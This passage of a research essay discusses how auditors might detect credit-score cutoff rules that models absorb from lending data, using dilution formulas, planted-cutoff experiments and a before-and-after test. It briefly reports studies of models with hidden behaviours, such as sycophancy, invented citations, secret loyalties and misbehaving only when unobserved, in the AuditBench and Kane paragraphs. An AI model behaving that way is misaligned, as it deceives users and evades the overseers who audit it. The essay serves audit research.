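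A third study points toward later training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether hints in a prompt, such as a suggested answer, change a model's reply. In four of five model families, the pretrained version changed its reply in about 0.2 to 4 percent as many cases as the tuned version. The pretrained models already contained traces of the bias, and tuning made those traces three to five times stronger.

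These results are compatible because a favorite butterfly and a tendency to follow hints are different kinds of bias. None of the studies tested a numeric cutoff, and it isn't obvious which kind a cutoff would resemble. An auditor could find out by running a sweep on each released stage of Olmo 3. If a jump appeared only after tuning, it might come from the people who wrote or rated the tuning examples rather than from lenders.

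### When a rule leaves no jump

The reverse inference is weaker still. An auditor who finds no jump can't conclude that there was no rule, because most rules lose much of their sharpness on the way into a model. When several institutions contribute to the data, the jump at any one cutoff is roughly:

pooled jump = w × a × J

Here w is the share of nearby cases from institutions that use this cutoff, a is the share of those cases in which people follow it, and J is the jump if everyone followed it. Suppose a minimum score would change the approval rate by 80 points if everyone followed it, but staff follow it half the time and the lender provides a tenth of the nearby cases. The jump shrinks from 80 points to 4. When approval rates are near 50 percent, detecting a jump of 40 points between two neighboring scores takes about 21 answers at each score, but detecting a jump of 4 points takes about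 2,450.

Averaging can also create a rule that nobody used. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, warns that a single model of how people from many cultures would distribute aid could produce a rule that none of them holds. If half the lenders required a score of 600 and half required 640, a smooth model might show a gradual rise in approvals centered on 620.

A quota can turn a jump into a gradual slope, loose adherence to a rule can turn a jump in deaths into a reversal, and some models can't represent jumps at all. An auditor who finds no jump should therefore report the smallest one the test could have detected, such as "no jump above 5 points between 600 and 640", rather than report that no rule exists.

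### Planting a cutoff

All these tests are indirect because nobody knows the right answer for a real model. Nowak's solution was to write the answer first. He generated 5.6 million artificial survey sessions from people with hidden preferences, then checked whether his model could recover them. The same approach would provide the most convincing test of the methods for finding human rules:

1. Take realistic loan decisions in which approval rises smoothly with the credit score. Choose a cutoff at random, such as 637, so that nobody can guess it.
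2. Make two versions of the training data, one with a jump at the cutoff and one without. Keep the overall approval rate and everything else the same.
3. Train several models on each version, with different random seeds.
4. Give the models to auditors who don't know which are which, and have them report any cutoffs they find.
5. Count how often they find the planted cutoff, how far off its location is, and how often they report one that isn't there.

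Researchers should repeat the experiment with smaller jumps, looser adherence to the rule and several lenders. To test the fifth premise, they should train some models only on decisions and others on documents that state the rule.

False reports matter as much as successes. Suppose auditors find 80 percent of planted cutoffs and report a false one in 10 percent of the clean models. If one in 20 lending models outside the experiment has an inherited cutoff, only about 30 percent of the models they flag will have one. The experiment also needs many clean models, because even if auditors made no false reports in 60 of them, their false-report rate could still be as high as about 5 percent.

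Parts of this experiment have already been done. Researchers have planted jumps in training data on bicycle rentals and house prices, but they knew where to look for them. *Free Discontinuity Regression* (2023) planted jumps of several sizes in simulated data and counted missed and false locations. Both error rates fell quickly toward zero, but the paper tested a statistical method on data, not an auditor working backward from a trained model.

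*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly an audit can go wrong without such a check. The paper studies whether language models treat a combination of identities differently from what the separate effects of those identities would predict. In 150 artificial data sets with no such combined effects, a standard criterion flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 subgroups. Its significance test shuffled people's identities, which removed every effect of identity, so the criterion counted separate effects as combined ones. The paper's own test removed only the combined effects. It flagged an average of 0.09 subgroups per data set and recovered 84 percent of planted effects. Similarly, artificial data for testing a cutoff should keep the smooth effect of the credit score and remove only the jump.

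*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest collection of language models with planted behaviors. It covers 56 models and 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, invented citations and secret political loyalties. None of the behaviors is a numeric cutoff. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of its attempts, and the best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent. But an attempt counted as a success if any of ten guesses was right, and all 56 models had a hidden behavior, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

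The collection does include both routes in the fifth premise, since some models learned their behavior from documents that described it and others from conversations that demonstrated it. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80 percent of attempts on the document-trained models and did much worse on the others. This suggests that rules learned only from examples will be harder to discover through conversation, although a numeric sweep doesn't depend on the model describing its own behavior.

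*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing controls. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when the prompt suggested that nobody was checking, and five matched models without the hidden behavior. They could not tell the two groups apart using ten kinds of prompting attack. They then trained all ten models on open examples of the behavior, letting only 5 percent of each model's parameters change. The models that already had the behavior learned it more readily. An auditor could try this with examples of a 620 minimum, but would need to suspect that number beforehand and have a similar model without the rule.

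No published testbed seems to combine a numeric cutoff in a language model's training data, matched clean models and auditors who don't know the answer. *Connecting the Dots* planted a cutoff at 3, but nobody had to search for it.

### Before and after a rule change

Real rule changes offer a cheaper version of the experiment. Fannie Mae dropped its minimum score of 620 in November 2025, so a researcher could train the same type of model on decisions from before and after that date and compare the jumps:

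effect of the change = [J(620) before − J(620) after] − average of the same difference at placebo scores

Subtracting the placebo scores removes changes that affected the whole market. A positive result would be good evidence that the earlier jump came from the rule, because neither nature nor the type of model changed on that date. A result near zero would be less clear, because lenders can keep their own minimum of 620 after Fannie Mae drops the requirement.

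The comparison works less well for language models. The training data for a 2027 model will still include decades of text about the 620 minimum, along with news reports of its removal. Two releases from one company also usually differ in many other ways.

### Three cases

The premises fare quite differently in three of the best-known examples.

| Premise | Creatinine, hospital models | P-value of 0.05, language models | Peaks at round numbers, language models |
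|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In the behavior | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Learned from data | Probably | Probably | Unclear |
| 3. People decided differently | Yes for treatment, unclear for deaths | Yes | No evidence |
| 4. An institution's rule | Unclear | Yes, as a convention | Not applicable |
| 5. Silently absorbed | Yes | Mostly not | Not applicable |

The fourth premise is the weak point in the argument about creatinine, because the levels at which dialysis became more common don't match the threshold in the intensive care scores, and the treatment records come from a single hospital. The argument from the peaks in GPT-4o-mini's answers about stocks fails at an earlier premise, because there is no sign that investors decide differently at exact multiples of 10.

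The 0.05 threshold satisfies the first four premises fairly easily, but the fifth is harder to satisfy because the models have certainly read about the threshold. They may have learned its misuse from examples rather than explicit instruction. Textbooks don't tell readers to stop expecting the better drug to work once the p-value passes 0.05, but many researchers write as though readers should. The models could also have learned the misuse from papers that criticize it, if Yechiam and Tarabeih are right about how biases spread. A developer could investigate by training two matched models, one on ordinary scientific text and the other on the same text with every explicit mention of the threshold removed, then varying the p-value across a range in both.
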